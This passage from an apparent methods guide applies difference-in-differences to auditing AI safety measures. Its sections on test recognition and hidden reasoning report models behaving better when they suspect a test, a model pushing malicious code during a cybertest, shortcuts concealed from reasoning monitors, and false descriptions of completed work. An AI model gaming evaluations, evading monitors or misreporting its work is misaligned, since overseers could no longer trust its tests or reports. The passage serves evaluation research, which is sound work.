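$$\text{ATT}(g,t)=E[Y_t(g)-Y_t(0)\mid G=g],$$

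where $Y_t(g)$ is the outcome in period $t$ after adoption in period $g$. With no adjustment for the kind of prompt, the estimate is again a subtraction of four averages:

$$(\bar Y_{g,t}-\bar Y_{g,g-1})-(\bar Y_{C,t}-\bar Y_{C,g-1}).$$

The comparison group $C$ contains only developers that still lack the intervention in period $t$. The auditor would work through the example as follows.

1. For E at release 2, compare its change since release 1 with the changes at F and G. The effect is −4.
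2. For E at release 3, compare its change since release 1 with G's. F has adopted by now, so the auditor leaves it out. The effect is −8.
3. For F at release 3, compare its change since release 2 with G's. The effect is −4.
4. Average the three effects, or group them by time since adoption, which gives −4 for the first release with the intervention and −8 for the second.

The −8 comes from E alone, so the effect at F's second release with the intervention may differ. Without G, the auditor could estimate only the first of the three effects, because no untreated comparison would remain at release 3, and later data from E and F wouldn't help.

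The auditor may also restrict the comparison group to developers that never adopt. The parallel trends assumption then has to hold for those developers (*Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions*, 2025). This may be a poor choice for safety measures, because a developer that never adopts a common safeguard is probably unusual in other ways. Developers that will adopt soon are more likely to resemble E, although they may already be making their models stricter in preparation.

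### Releases on different dates

The example also assumes that all three developers release models on the same dates, which rarely happens. Matching measurements by calendar date helps but can still fail if releases are infrequent.

Suppose that every ordinary release lowers a developer's harmful-output rate by 3 points. One developer ships models in January and May, and the May model also includes an intervention that lowers the rate by another 4 points. A second developer ships ordinary models in March and July. An auditor who measures both developers in April and June will find that the first developer's rate fell by 7 points and the second's didn't change, so the estimated effect is −7 points. Measuring in February and June gives the correct estimate of −4, because each developer shipped one model in between. The auditor should choose a window that contains the same number of releases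 from each developer, or one long enough that a single extra release makes little difference.

For live traffic, the release date may not be the date of exposure, because some customers keep using an old model for months. He et al. had this problem with new AI models released during their study. They couldn't tell from their data which model a programmer was using, so they treated each release date only as the earliest month exposure could have begun. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could record the share of traffic that had moved to the new model each week.

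### Larger and smaller doses

When developers adopt the same measure to different degrees, a study can compare those who use it heavily with those who use it lightly. A stronger effect among the heavy users looks like good evidence that the measure works. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) shows that inferring what more of the measure would achieve requires a further assumption.

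Suppose developer L uses a new method to rewrite 30% of its safety training data, and developer H uses it to rewrite 90%. A third developer doesn't use the method.

| | Dose | Change in harmful-output rate | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed developer | 0 | +2 points | n/a |
| L | 0.3 | −1 point | −3 points |
| H | 0.9 | −7 points | −9 points |

Subtracting the unexposed developer's change gives an effect of −3 points at L and −9 at H. Both estimates and their average of −6 require only ordinary parallel trends.

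The gap of 6 points between L and H is harder to interpret. H may have rewritten so much of its data because early trials showed that the method suited its model unusually well. Suppose that L would have reached an effect of only −5 points if it had also rewritten 90%. Then

$$\underbrace{-9-(-3)}_{-6}=\underbrace{[-5-(-3)]}_{\text{higher dose at L: }-2}+\underbrace{[-9-(-5)]}_{\text{selection: }-4}.$$

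L would gain only 2 of the 6 points from the higher dose. The other 4 are *selection*, a difference between the developers in how well the same dose works. Callaway and colleagues instead split the 6 points using the effect that a dose of 0.3 would have had on H. The auditor can't observe that effect either.

The three changes in the table lie exactly on a straight line, falling by 1 point for every additional 10% of data rewritten, so a regression of the changes on the dose would fit perfectly. A regulator who relied on it would expect L to improve by another 6 points if it rewrote 90% of its data, when the true improvement would be 2 points.

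To read the line as the effect of a higher dose, the auditor has to assume *strong parallel trends*. With $D$ now standing for the dose, this means that for every dose $d$,

$$E[Y_1(d)-Y_0(0)]=E[Y_1(d)-Y_0(0)\mid D=d].$$

The left side is the average change that all the developers would have had at dose $d$, and the right side is the average change among those that received it. In the example, H's rate fell by 7 points at a dose of 0.9, while L's would have fallen by only 3. The assumption fails unless the unexposed developer's rate would have fallen enough at that dose to bring the average fall across all the developers to 7 points.

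Strong parallel trends is usually harder to believe than the ordinary version, which concerns only how rates would have moved without the intervention. The strong version also restricts how the intervention's effect can differ between developers, and developers choose their doses partly based on how well it works for them. Releases from before adoption can't be used to test the strong version, because every developer's dose was zero then and their past trends don't show how they would respond to a higher one. Callaway and colleagues observe that applied researchers often state the ordinary assumption and then interpret their results as if they had made the strong one.

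A hospital study shows how much this can matter. In 1983, Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, stopped subsidizing hospitals' labor costs but kept its subsidy for capital such as equipment. Hospitals with more Medicare patients were more exposed to the change. Callaway and colleagues estimate that the reform raised the ratio of capital to labor by about 18% on average, 1.5 times what the usual regression implies. The estimated effect of additional exposure was large at low levels of exposure but slightly negative at most others. They regard this as a reason to doubt strong parallel trends, the economic theory behind the original study, or both.

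Timing and dose can also vary together. Yu (2026), in *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, shows that the usual regression then mixes two comparisons, one between adopters and developers that haven't yet adopted, and one between high and low doses among developers that adopted together. Yu recommends reporting them separately. In an application to hydraulic fracturing, the regression gave most weight to the comparison between adopters and non-adopters, even though these groups were already on different trends before drilling began. There was no clear sign of different prior trends between high and low doses.

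### A comparison group with some exposure

A training change affects every response, but a filter that covers 30% of traffic processes only that share of responses and leaves the rest untouched. When the share of treated responses merely rises more in the treated group than in the comparison group, economists call the design *fuzzy*.

Suppose that the share of developer A's traffic behind a filter rises from 0% to 80%, while B's rises from 10% to 30%. The usual estimate of −3 points is too small to be the filter's effect on the responses it covers, because A's coverage rose by only 60 points more than B's. A popular correction divides one difference-in-differences by the other:

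$$\frac{-3}{(0.8-0)-(0.3-0.1)}=\frac{-3}{0.6}=-5\text{ points}.$$

de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2015), in *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences*, prove that this ratio has a causal meaning only under two further assumptions about the filter's effect. The effect has to be stable over time, and it has to be the same in both groups. If the filter lowers the rate by 9 points on the traffic it covers at B, the effect at A must be −6, since $0.8\times(-6)-0.2\times(-9)=-3$. If its effect at B is only −3, the effect at A is −4.5.

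They also offer two estimators that need no such assumptions about the effect, provided that the comparison group's coverage doesn't change. A developer whose filter has covered the same 10% of traffic throughout is therefore a better comparison than one that is gradually extending its filter. A later paper, *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020), also stresses that the groups compared should have started with the same level of treatment. For example, a developer that began at 10% may already have been filtering its riskiest traffic.

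### When nobody announces the change

All these methods need an adoption date, but developers sometimes change their safety policies without announcing the change. Regular monitoring can reveal such changes. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe early results from AI Watchman, the system that recorded GPT-5's refusals about abortion. Every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics. Overall refusal rates were between 1.2% and 3.9%, but in August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material related to Israel, though OpenAI hadn't announced a change.

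A series like this narrows the start of a change to about two weeks, but it can't show whether the developer intended the change or it was a side effect of another update. It also measures refusals of ordinary encyclopedia text, which are a poor proxy for the rate of harmful outputs.

Getting the date wrong usually makes an effect look smaller. Suppose an intervention immediately lowers the rate by 4 points, and the auditor compares the four months before the supposed adoption date with the four months after. If the real date was a month earlier, one of the "before" months already includes the effect, and the estimate is −3 points. The estimate is also −3 points if the real date was a month later, because one of the "after" months doesn't include the effect.

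Choosing the date by looking for a fall in harmful outputs creates the opposite error. Suppose a developer's true rate stays at 10% for a year, and the auditor grades 500 responses every two weeks. By chance alone, the largest drop from one sample to the next will average nearly 4 percentage points. An auditor who takes that drop as the sign of a new safeguard will estimate a substantial effect for a safeguard that doesn't exist. When each period has a separate sample, the auditor can guard against this error by using half of each sample to find the date and the other half to measure the effect.

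Finding the date from some other behavior is better still. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The company later lowered the target to 100, but its branches passed on the news at different times. The researchers checked the recorded dates against the number of queries people sent, which clustered near 200 until a branch switched and near 100 afterwards. An auditor could similarly date a new filter by the first appearance of its standard refusal message.

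### Six companies with one deadline

A common deadline removes the variation in timing that staggered designs need. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has since agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31, 2026, with minimum standards for those controls due a month later.

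If all six meet the deadline, none of them can serve as an untreated comparison for the others from January 2027. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) advises researchers to drop periods in which every unit has the treatment, because those periods contain no comparison group. Only companies that didn't sign could then serve as the comparison group, provided they don't adopt similar measures.

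Those companies may be poor matches. Mistral and Alibaba, for example, haven't signed, and their rates moved very differently from OpenAI's in the four-developer study. Anthropic, which has signed, was the closest match for OpenAI.

The deadline is also a poor guide to when exposure begins. A company may have had an internal safety team for years, in which case forming one by December changes nothing. Hiring an auditor can't affect a model's outputs until the auditor finds something and the company acts on it, and Stan notes that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output barely changed when management announced its target for everyone, but rose later as each programmer started using the tools. Gong and colleagues likewise based their causal estimates on the later change that reached branches at different times. They used the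 original 200-query rule, which began everywhere at once, only for description. An auditor of the accord could record when each company introduced each control and use those dates instead of the deadline. The "before" data should come from before the signing in September, since companies may have started preparing then.

The auditor also has to choose an outcome that the accord could plausibly affect. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the planned controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The controls might do this without changing how often a chatbot gives harmful answers.

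An auditor could also compare the signatories by how much the accord required them to change, comparing companies that already had most of the required controls with those that had few. Callaway and colleagues cite a similar study by the economist David Card of a rise in the US federal minimum wage, which applied in every state. Card compared states by the share of teenagers who had been earning less than the new minimum. Without an untreated group, however, this design depends entirely on strong parallel trends. A company that had few controls may also have had more failures that were easy to prevent, in which case its improvement would overstate what the same controls could do elsewhere.

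## Whether the model changed or the measurement did

Even with a good comparison group and accurate adoption dates, an auditor sees only measured rates. A measured rate can change while the model stays the same if the auditor switches graders or testing conditions. It can also change because a new release is better at recognizing tests. Evaluating both developers' models the same way doesn't guarantee that these errors cancel.

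### A new grader for both developers

In this invented example, the true rate of harmful outputs is 10% for developer A and 40% for developer B in both periods. Between the periods, the auditor replaces the grader used for both developers. The old grader catches 90% of harmful outputs and clears 98% of harmless ones, while the new one catches 80% and clears 99%.

| | True rate | Old grader's figure | New grader's figure | Change |
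|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10% | 10.8% | 8.9% | −1.9 points |
| Developer B | 40% | 37.2% | 32.6% | −4.6 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate is $-1.9-(-4.6)=+2.7$ points. A's intervention appears to have made its model more harmful, although neither model changed.

To see why, let $p$ be the true rate, $s$ the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

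$$m=sp+f(1-p)=f+(s-f)\,p.$$

The new grader lowers $s-f$ from 0.88 to 0.79. B's measured rate falls further because B has more harmful responses for the new grader to miss, and the error is

$$(0.79-0.88)\times(10-40)=+2.7\text{ points}.$$

The error would disappear if A and B had the same true rate, or if $s$ and $f$ had changed by the same amount. It grows with the gap between the developers' true rates. The same change of grader would produce an error of 3.9 points if the gap were 43 points, like the one between OpenAI and Mistral in the four-developer study. Comparing proportional changes doesn't solve the problem. B's measured rate fell by 12% and A's by 18%, so the intervention would now seem to have reduced harm by about 0.6 points.

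Using one grader throughout avoids this error but still distorts the size of a real effect. If the old grader had labeled everything, a true effect of −3 points would have appeared as $0.88\times(-3)=-2.6$ points.

### How graders change between versions

Many evaluators use a language model as the grader and replace it when a newer version comes out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine learning research proposals. Across 14,882 model calls, the newer versions were not consistently harsher, so an auditor can't assume that replacing the grader biases scores downward.

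The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Gemma model was stricter on a set of test proposals, but the difference on the wider collection was small enough to be chance. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the wider collection the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so anyone reading the justifications might have thought the grader was working.

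Upgrading a grader can also make a series of measurements inconsistent, even when the new grader is better. The newer Qwen and Gemma models were better than their predecessors at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, but their scores were not interchangeable with the old ones.

If all the scores move by the same amount, Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting for the difference. If the new grader ranks items differently, they recommend scoring the old items again, because no formula can recover the new ranking from the old scores. If the new grader gives nearly everything the same score, they recommend not using it. They estimate that about 200 calls on items of known quality are enough to tell which of these has happened.

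The items in this check should resemble the material the grader will later score. The newer Mistral model failed on research proposals but could still tell good from bad when it reviewed code. For the same reason, these shifts may differ in size for graders of harmful outputs.

### False alarms in adversarial tests

Grading is especially hard when the prompts are adversarial, because attacks can produce strange or garbled responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated graders on five attack methods and four open-weight models. People labeled 6,642 responses that one automated grader had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On average, other automated graders did little better than chance at separating the harmful responses from the harmless ones.

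The study shows that false alarms are common in such tests. The researchers didn't ask people to label responses that the first grader had cleared, so we can't tell from the study how many harmful responses the grader missed.

The paper suggests multiplying a reported attack success rate by the grader's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. If a grader flags 40% of responses and 22% of its flags are correct, the corrected rate is about 9%. But precision depends on how common harmful responses are, so an auditor can't use one estimate everywhere. In the example above, 83% of the old grader's flags are correct for A and 97% for B. If an intervention cut A's true rate to 2%, the same grader would flag 3.8% of responses, and only 48% of those flags would be correct. An auditor who still used 83% would report 3.1% and understate the improvement.

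The measured rate also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and a test counts an attack as successful if any of 1,000 attempts is flagged. A model that never gives a harmful response would still fail the test 63% of the time. If the auditor makes more attempts in the later period, the measured rate will rise even if the model hasn't changed.

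A grader can also make more mistakes on one release than another. Suppose A's new release replaces short refusals with long, cautious answers, and the share of A's harmless responses that the grader wrongly flags rises from 2% to 5%. If 10% of A's responses are actually harmful, this adds 2.7 percentage points to A's measured rate. B's responses haven't changed style, so subtracting B's change doesn't remove the error.

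### Regrading the old responses

The best remedy is to grade the responses from both periods again, using one grader and checking its labels against people's.

1. Save the full text of every response, along with the prompt.
2. Choose one grader and fix both its version and its instructions.
3. Mix the responses from all four samples, hide the developer and date, and have the grader label them.
4. Have people label a random subset of each sample, including responses that the grader cleared.
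5. Use the people's labels to correct the rate in each sample.

This correction is the prediction-powered inference mentioned earlier. With $G$ for the grader's label and $H$ for the human one, the corrected rate in a sample is

$$\hat p=\underbrace{\bar G}_{\text{all responses}}+\underbrace{\overline{H-G}}_{\text{human-labeled subset}}.$$

If the auditor used the new grader from the example, the correction would average +1.1 points for A and +7.4 for B, which would bring the measured rates back to 10% and 40%. Correcting each sample separately works even if the grader makes more mistakes on one developer's responses.

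The human check requires many labels. With 500 human labels in each of the four samples, the correction alone contributes a standard error of about 2.1 points to the difference-in-differences estimate. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 2,200 labels per sample. Human labels aren't perfect either, as the disagreements among OpenAI's clinicians showed. The same people should label the old and new responses together, because a team's standards may drift over time.

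In one test, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking grade responses from five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. This kept the grader constant across releases, but GPT-5 Thinking was also grading its own responses, and a model may judge its own style more favorably. An outside auditor would do better to choose a grader from a company that isn't part of the comparison.

Regrading is impossible if a developer published only its rates. The auditor could try to estimate the true rate from the measured one, using $p=(m-f)/(s-f)$, but the result is sensitive to small errors in what the auditor assumes about the grader. If the auditor believed that the new grader caught 85% of harmful responses when it really caught 80%, the false effect would shrink only from +2.7 points to +1.8.

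### Detecting a change of grader during monitoring

An evaluator who monitors a model continuously needs to know quickly whether a change in scores comes from the model or the grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled responses and regularly having the current grader score some of them. Unlike answers to anchor prompts, which each release generates anew, these responses never change, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels shifts, the grader must have changed.

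Li measures the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. Let $g_i$ be the gap on the $i$th check, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $q_0$ be its average before monitoring began. A bet that the gap has fallen grows as

$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1+\lambda_i(q_0-g_i)\right],$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing $g_i$. A second series bets that the gap has risen. If the grader hasn't changed, neither series is expected to make money, and the chance that $W_n$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The evaluator can therefore look after every check without increasing the risk of a false alarm. By contrast, when Li repeated an ordinary significance test after each new result, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

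Another process tracks the scores of the model's new responses. If both raise an alarm at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the grader. This attribution was correct in all 60 runs where the grader's version had changed. When Li instead gave the grader stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. These graders scored the general quality of responses, not harm.

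Under this rule, if a model becomes less safe just as its grader changes, the method will attribute the whole change in results to the grader. The evaluator would have to regrade the responses to find how much of the change came from the model. A fixed set of old responses also can't show whether the grader has trouble with the style of a new release, so people still need to label some new responses.

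### The date in the system prompt

The test can change without anyone editing it. Many models' system prompts include the current date, which software fills in automatically. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only that date for six open-weight models on four tests of general ability. Replacing one date from 2024 to 2026 with another switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. Most of the switches canceled out, so accuracy typically moved by only about 2 points.

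The effect on jailbreaks was larger. Zahran and colleagues had 786 saved jailbreaks that worked every time against a small Llama model on one date. On eight other plausible dates, only 68% to 85% worked. Against a larger Llama model, 84% to 90% of 472 saved jailbreaks still worked. An auditor who reran these collections later could report a fall of 15% to 32% for the small model and 10% to 16% for the large one, although neither had changed. Subtracting one fall from the other could leave a false effect of several points.

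Much of this fall comes from the selection effect described earlier, because the researchers kept only the jailbreaks that had worked on the original date. Results were more stable for prompts chosen without regard to the outcome. On a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, no plausible date significantly changed how often any of the six models refused.

Auditors can avoid the problem by setting the same date in every test and recording it. None of the 11 widely used evaluation packages that Zahran and colleagues examined does this by default. An auditor who tests a developer's app usually can't control the system prompt.

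### Testing the model or the product

Developers sell access to their models through an API, a connection for other software, and also offer them in consumer apps with extra filters and instructions. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested both for a study of proposed Canadian legislation. They ran 420 automated attacks, each a conversation of several turns, and had a separate model grade the responses. These are the attack success rates:

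| | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |

Meta's app did best of the three because a filter blocked harmful requests before they reached the model. If Meta had introduced the filter between two releases, difference-in-differences on the models' responses could have given an estimate near zero for a very effective safeguard.

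The 24-point gap for ChatGPT is harder to explain. Steel and colleagues tested one model through the API, but the app mostly used a smaller one and sometimes a more powerful one, so they couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the app's safeguards. Gemini's app did 5 points worse than its API, but with about 60 attacks on each, that difference could easily be chance.

Testing through the API instead of the app can reverse the sign of an estimate. Suppose a developer adds a strong filter to its app and then relaxes the model's refusals, because the filter will catch most of the harmful responses. The rate of harmful responses might rise from 12% to 15% through the API while falling from 11% to 5% in the app. Both changes are real, but only the fall in the app describes what its users receive. An auditor who tests the app should also record which model it was using.

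### Models that recognize tests

A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test can make a release look safer than it is in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

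Considering that it might be in a test doesn't always affect what a model does. In Anthropic's audit, researchers used tools that examine a model's internal activity, and judged that recognizing a test had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. The figures for three other Claude models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this recognition made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. An auditor would need that information to correct an estimate.

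Let $\rho$ be the share of test prompts on which a model recognizes the test, and let $\delta$ be the resulting reduction in its harm rate on those prompts. The measured rate is too low by $\rho\delta$. If $\delta$ stays constant for each developer, the error in the estimate is

$$\text{bias}=-\left(\delta_A\,\Delta\rho_A-\delta_B\,\Delta\rho_B\right),$$

where $\Delta\rho$ is the change in recognition between the periods. Suppose $\delta$ is 6 points at both developers. If recognition rises from 30% to 80% at A and from 30% to 50% at B, the estimate is 1.8 points too favorable to the intervention. Equal increases in recognition would cancel here, but not if recognition affects the two models differently. If $\delta$ were 6 points at A and 2 at B, a rise of 50 percentage points at both would still make the estimate 2 points too favorable.

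Two releases from the same company can differ greatly in how much their behavior changes when they are told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that tempted Anthropic's models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that described the test as a benchmark of agents' behavior reduced the shortcut rate from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The newer model therefore looks 23 percentage points better without the line and 46 points better with it.

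Test recognition also rises at different speeds in different countries. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the research lab Neo Research found that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognize tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, writes that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the American level within months. An auditor who used a Chinese developer as the comparison for an American company during those months might have missed part of a real effect, because the Chinese developer's measured harm rate could have fallen as its models got better at recognizing tests.

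The bias can also be in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in safety tests with their behavior in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a false description of the purpose had the opposite effect to a true one. Models that wrongly guess the purpose of a test may therefore look less safe than they are, in which case $\delta$ is negative.

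A dispute about Claude shows how hard it is to separate the effects of better training from those of a model recognizing that it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less but mentioned being tested more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the improvement. Comparing Claude with another company's models wouldn't settle the matter unless test recognition had the same effect on the measured change at both companies.

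Replaying real conversations, as described earlier, reduces the problem. If a test has to be artificial, an auditor could run each release with different clues about the test's purpose and measure how much the harm rate changes.

### When the evidence of misbehavior disappears

Some graders rely on a model's written reasoning, as OpenAI's monitor did for GPT-6 Astra, and an intervention can change that reasoning. Google described such a case in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During a training run, Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but undisclosed ones rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A grader that relied on the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement.

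In the earlier formula, the training lowered $s$ only for the treated model. Suppose A's and B's models both misbehave in 10% of tasks throughout, and the grader catches 90% of cases in the first period. If training makes the reasoning of A's model less revealing, and the grader then catches only 50% of its cases, A's measured rate falls from 9% to 5% while B's stays at 9%. The estimate is −4 percentage points, although A's model misbehaves as often as before.

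Regrading the same reasoning can't recover what the model left out. The auditor has to examine what the model did, such as the files it changed or the code it submitted. A model's own account can mislead even human reviewers. When peralice first looked at Fable 5.2's runs, some of the automated grader's accusations seemed mistaken because the model's descriptions of its work looked honest, but the code showed that those descriptions were false.

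### Refusals and harmless answers

Some graders check only whether a model refused, so they count every answer as a failure, even one that responds to a dangerous request with safe information. Suppose a developer trains its model to give such safe answers more often, with the following invented results.

| Response to a harmful request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 20% |
| Harmless answer | 40% | 72% |
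| Harmful answer | 10% | 8% |

The harmful-output rate fell by 2 points, but a grader that counted every response except a refusal as a failure would report a 30-point rise, from 50% to 80%. Subtracting the change at another developer whose responses stayed the same would not remove this error from the estimate.

Graders also disagree about whether a response is harmful if its instructions wouldn't work. The human labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count such a response as harmful. They used a five-level scale, with explicit refusals at 1, evasive responses at 2 and increasing degrees of compliance from 3 to 5. Huang and colleagues required a full answer to the malicious question before counting a response as harmful. If a new release becomes more capable but complies just as often, its measured rate of harmful outputs could stay the same by the first standard and rise by the second.

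A developer can also reduce its harmful-output rate to zero by making its model refuse everything. Steel and colleagues left excessive refusals out of their audit, arguing that products that refuse too much already lose out to competitors. That is reasonable for an audit of harm, but a developer deciding whether to keep a safeguard also needs to know how often it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The auditor can measure this by giving each release harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If A's refusals of such prompts rose from 6% to 20% while B's stayed at 6%, and the two would have moved in parallel without the intervention, then the intervention made A's model refuse another 14 of every 100 such prompts.

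## How much uncertainty a few developers leave

Even with perfect graders and test conditions, two developers' harm rates would not change by exactly the same amount from one release to the next. Before attributing a gap to an intervention, the auditor needs to know how large such gaps usually are. Testing more prompts doesn't show this, because every response from GPT-5 comes from one training run and one refusal policy. Similarly, giving one patient a drug and measuring their blood pressure 726 times would produce a precise average for that patient but little evidence about the drug's effect. The intervention varies only by developer and release, so thousands of responses from four developers amount to four observations of how a harm rate changes.

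### Two standard errors for the same data

In the four-developer study, attack success changed by +8 points at OpenAI, +10 at Anthropic, −7 at Mistral and −5 at Alibaba. Suppose again that only OpenAI introduced an intervention. Developer $j$'s measured change is

$$\Delta_j=\lambda+\tau D_j+W_j+e_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is the change all developers share, $\tau$ is the effect, $W_j$ is whatever else happened at that developer, and $e_j$ is the error from testing a limited number of responses.

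A simplified calculation ignores $W_j$ and treats the 726 responses behind each rate as independent. Comparing GPT with Mistral's Pixtral gives $8-(-7)=+15$ points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19(0.81)+0.27(0.73)+0.62(0.38)+0.55(0.45)}{726}}=3.4\text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval runs from about 8 to 22 points, which looks like strong evidence of harm.

The alternative is to estimate the size of $W_j$ from the spread of the untreated developers. Their average change is $(10-7-5)/3=-0.7$, so the estimate for OpenAI is +8.7 points. The standard deviation of the three changes is 9.3, and the standard error is

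$$9.3\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac13}=10.7\text{ points}.$$

Estimating one average from three changes leaves two degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. It runs from −37 to +55 points. The upper end is impossible because GPT-5's attack success rate was only 27%, but the interval is still too wide to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm. If we counted only the noise in responses, the standard error of the +8.7 estimate would be 2.6 points.

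The small standard errors are correct for some purposes, as Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich discuss in *Inference with few treated units* (2025). An interval that accounts only for the sampling of individuals within each group is valid for the effect plus the difference in the groups' own shocks, here $\tau+W_A-W_B$. An auditor can therefore say with confidence that GPT's rate rose relative to Pixtral's on prompts like these, but not that the intervention caused the rise.

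### Clustering, and why it fails here

Economists faced the same problem when estimating the effects of state laws. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, invented laws, assigned them at random to 25 of the 50 US states, and estimated their effect on women's wages over 21 years. Because the laws were fictitious, a sound test at the 5% level would find an effect about 5% of the time. With about 540,000 individual wages and no correction, they found one 67.5% of the time. Allowing for shocks shared by everyone in a state in a given year reduced this only to 44%, because a state with unusually high wages one year tends to have them the next year too.

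The usual remedy is to *cluster* the standard errors by state, which allows any pattern of correlation among one state's observations. This works well with 50 states but less well with only a few. Bertrand and colleagues also tried the block bootstrap, which redraws whole states at random to see how much the estimate varies. They tried a much simpler method too, which averages each state's data into one "before" and one "after" figure and adjusts for the small number of states.

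| Number of states | False alarms, block bootstrap | False alarms, before-and-after averages | Chance of detecting a real 2% effect, before-and-after averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5% | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| 6 | 43.5% | 6.8% | 7.0% |

Even with six states, averaging keeps the false alarm rate near 5%, but it detects a real 2% effect only slightly more often than that because six states contain too little information.

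Clustered standard errors are even less reliable when only one developer is treated. The regression fits that developer's change exactly, leaving a residual of zero, so the clustered formula in effect assumes that developer has no noise. In the four-developer data, the clustered standard error would be 4.4 points before any small-sample adjustment, so the estimate of +8.7 would be just significant at the 5% level. Alvarez and colleagues simulated one treated unit and 100 untreated ones with no true effect, and a test of this kind found a significant effect 84% of the time. With five treated units, it still did so 15% of the time. They advise against reporting clustered standard errors when only one group is treated.

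### Learning about noise from the untreated developers

The calculation that gave 10.7 points follows Donald and Lang (2007), *Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data*. They show that with few groups the test statistic can follow a t distribution, whose wide tails account for the uncertainty about the spread. This holds exactly only if the $W_j$ are independent draws from one normal distribution, with the same variance at every developer. Three changes are too few to check that assumption.

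Conley and Taber, in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, drop the assumption that noise is normally distributed. They prove that adding untreated groups doesn't remove the noise from the few treated groups, so the estimate doesn't converge to the true effect. But if treated and untreated groups have the same kind of noise, the untreated groups' changes show how large that noise tends to be. An auditor with 50 untreated developers could estimate how often a change as unusual as OpenAI's occurs without an intervention, but three developers would give only a crude estimate.

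A permutation test applies the same reasoning to small numbers. In a working-paper version, Bertrand and colleagues (2002) proposed comparing the real estimate with the estimates for placebo laws. Here the auditor would pretend that each developer in turn was the treated one, and compare its change with the average of the other three:

| Developer treated in the test | Estimate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | +8.7 points |
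| Anthropic | +11.3 points |
| Mistral | −11.3 points |
| Alibaba | −8.7 points |

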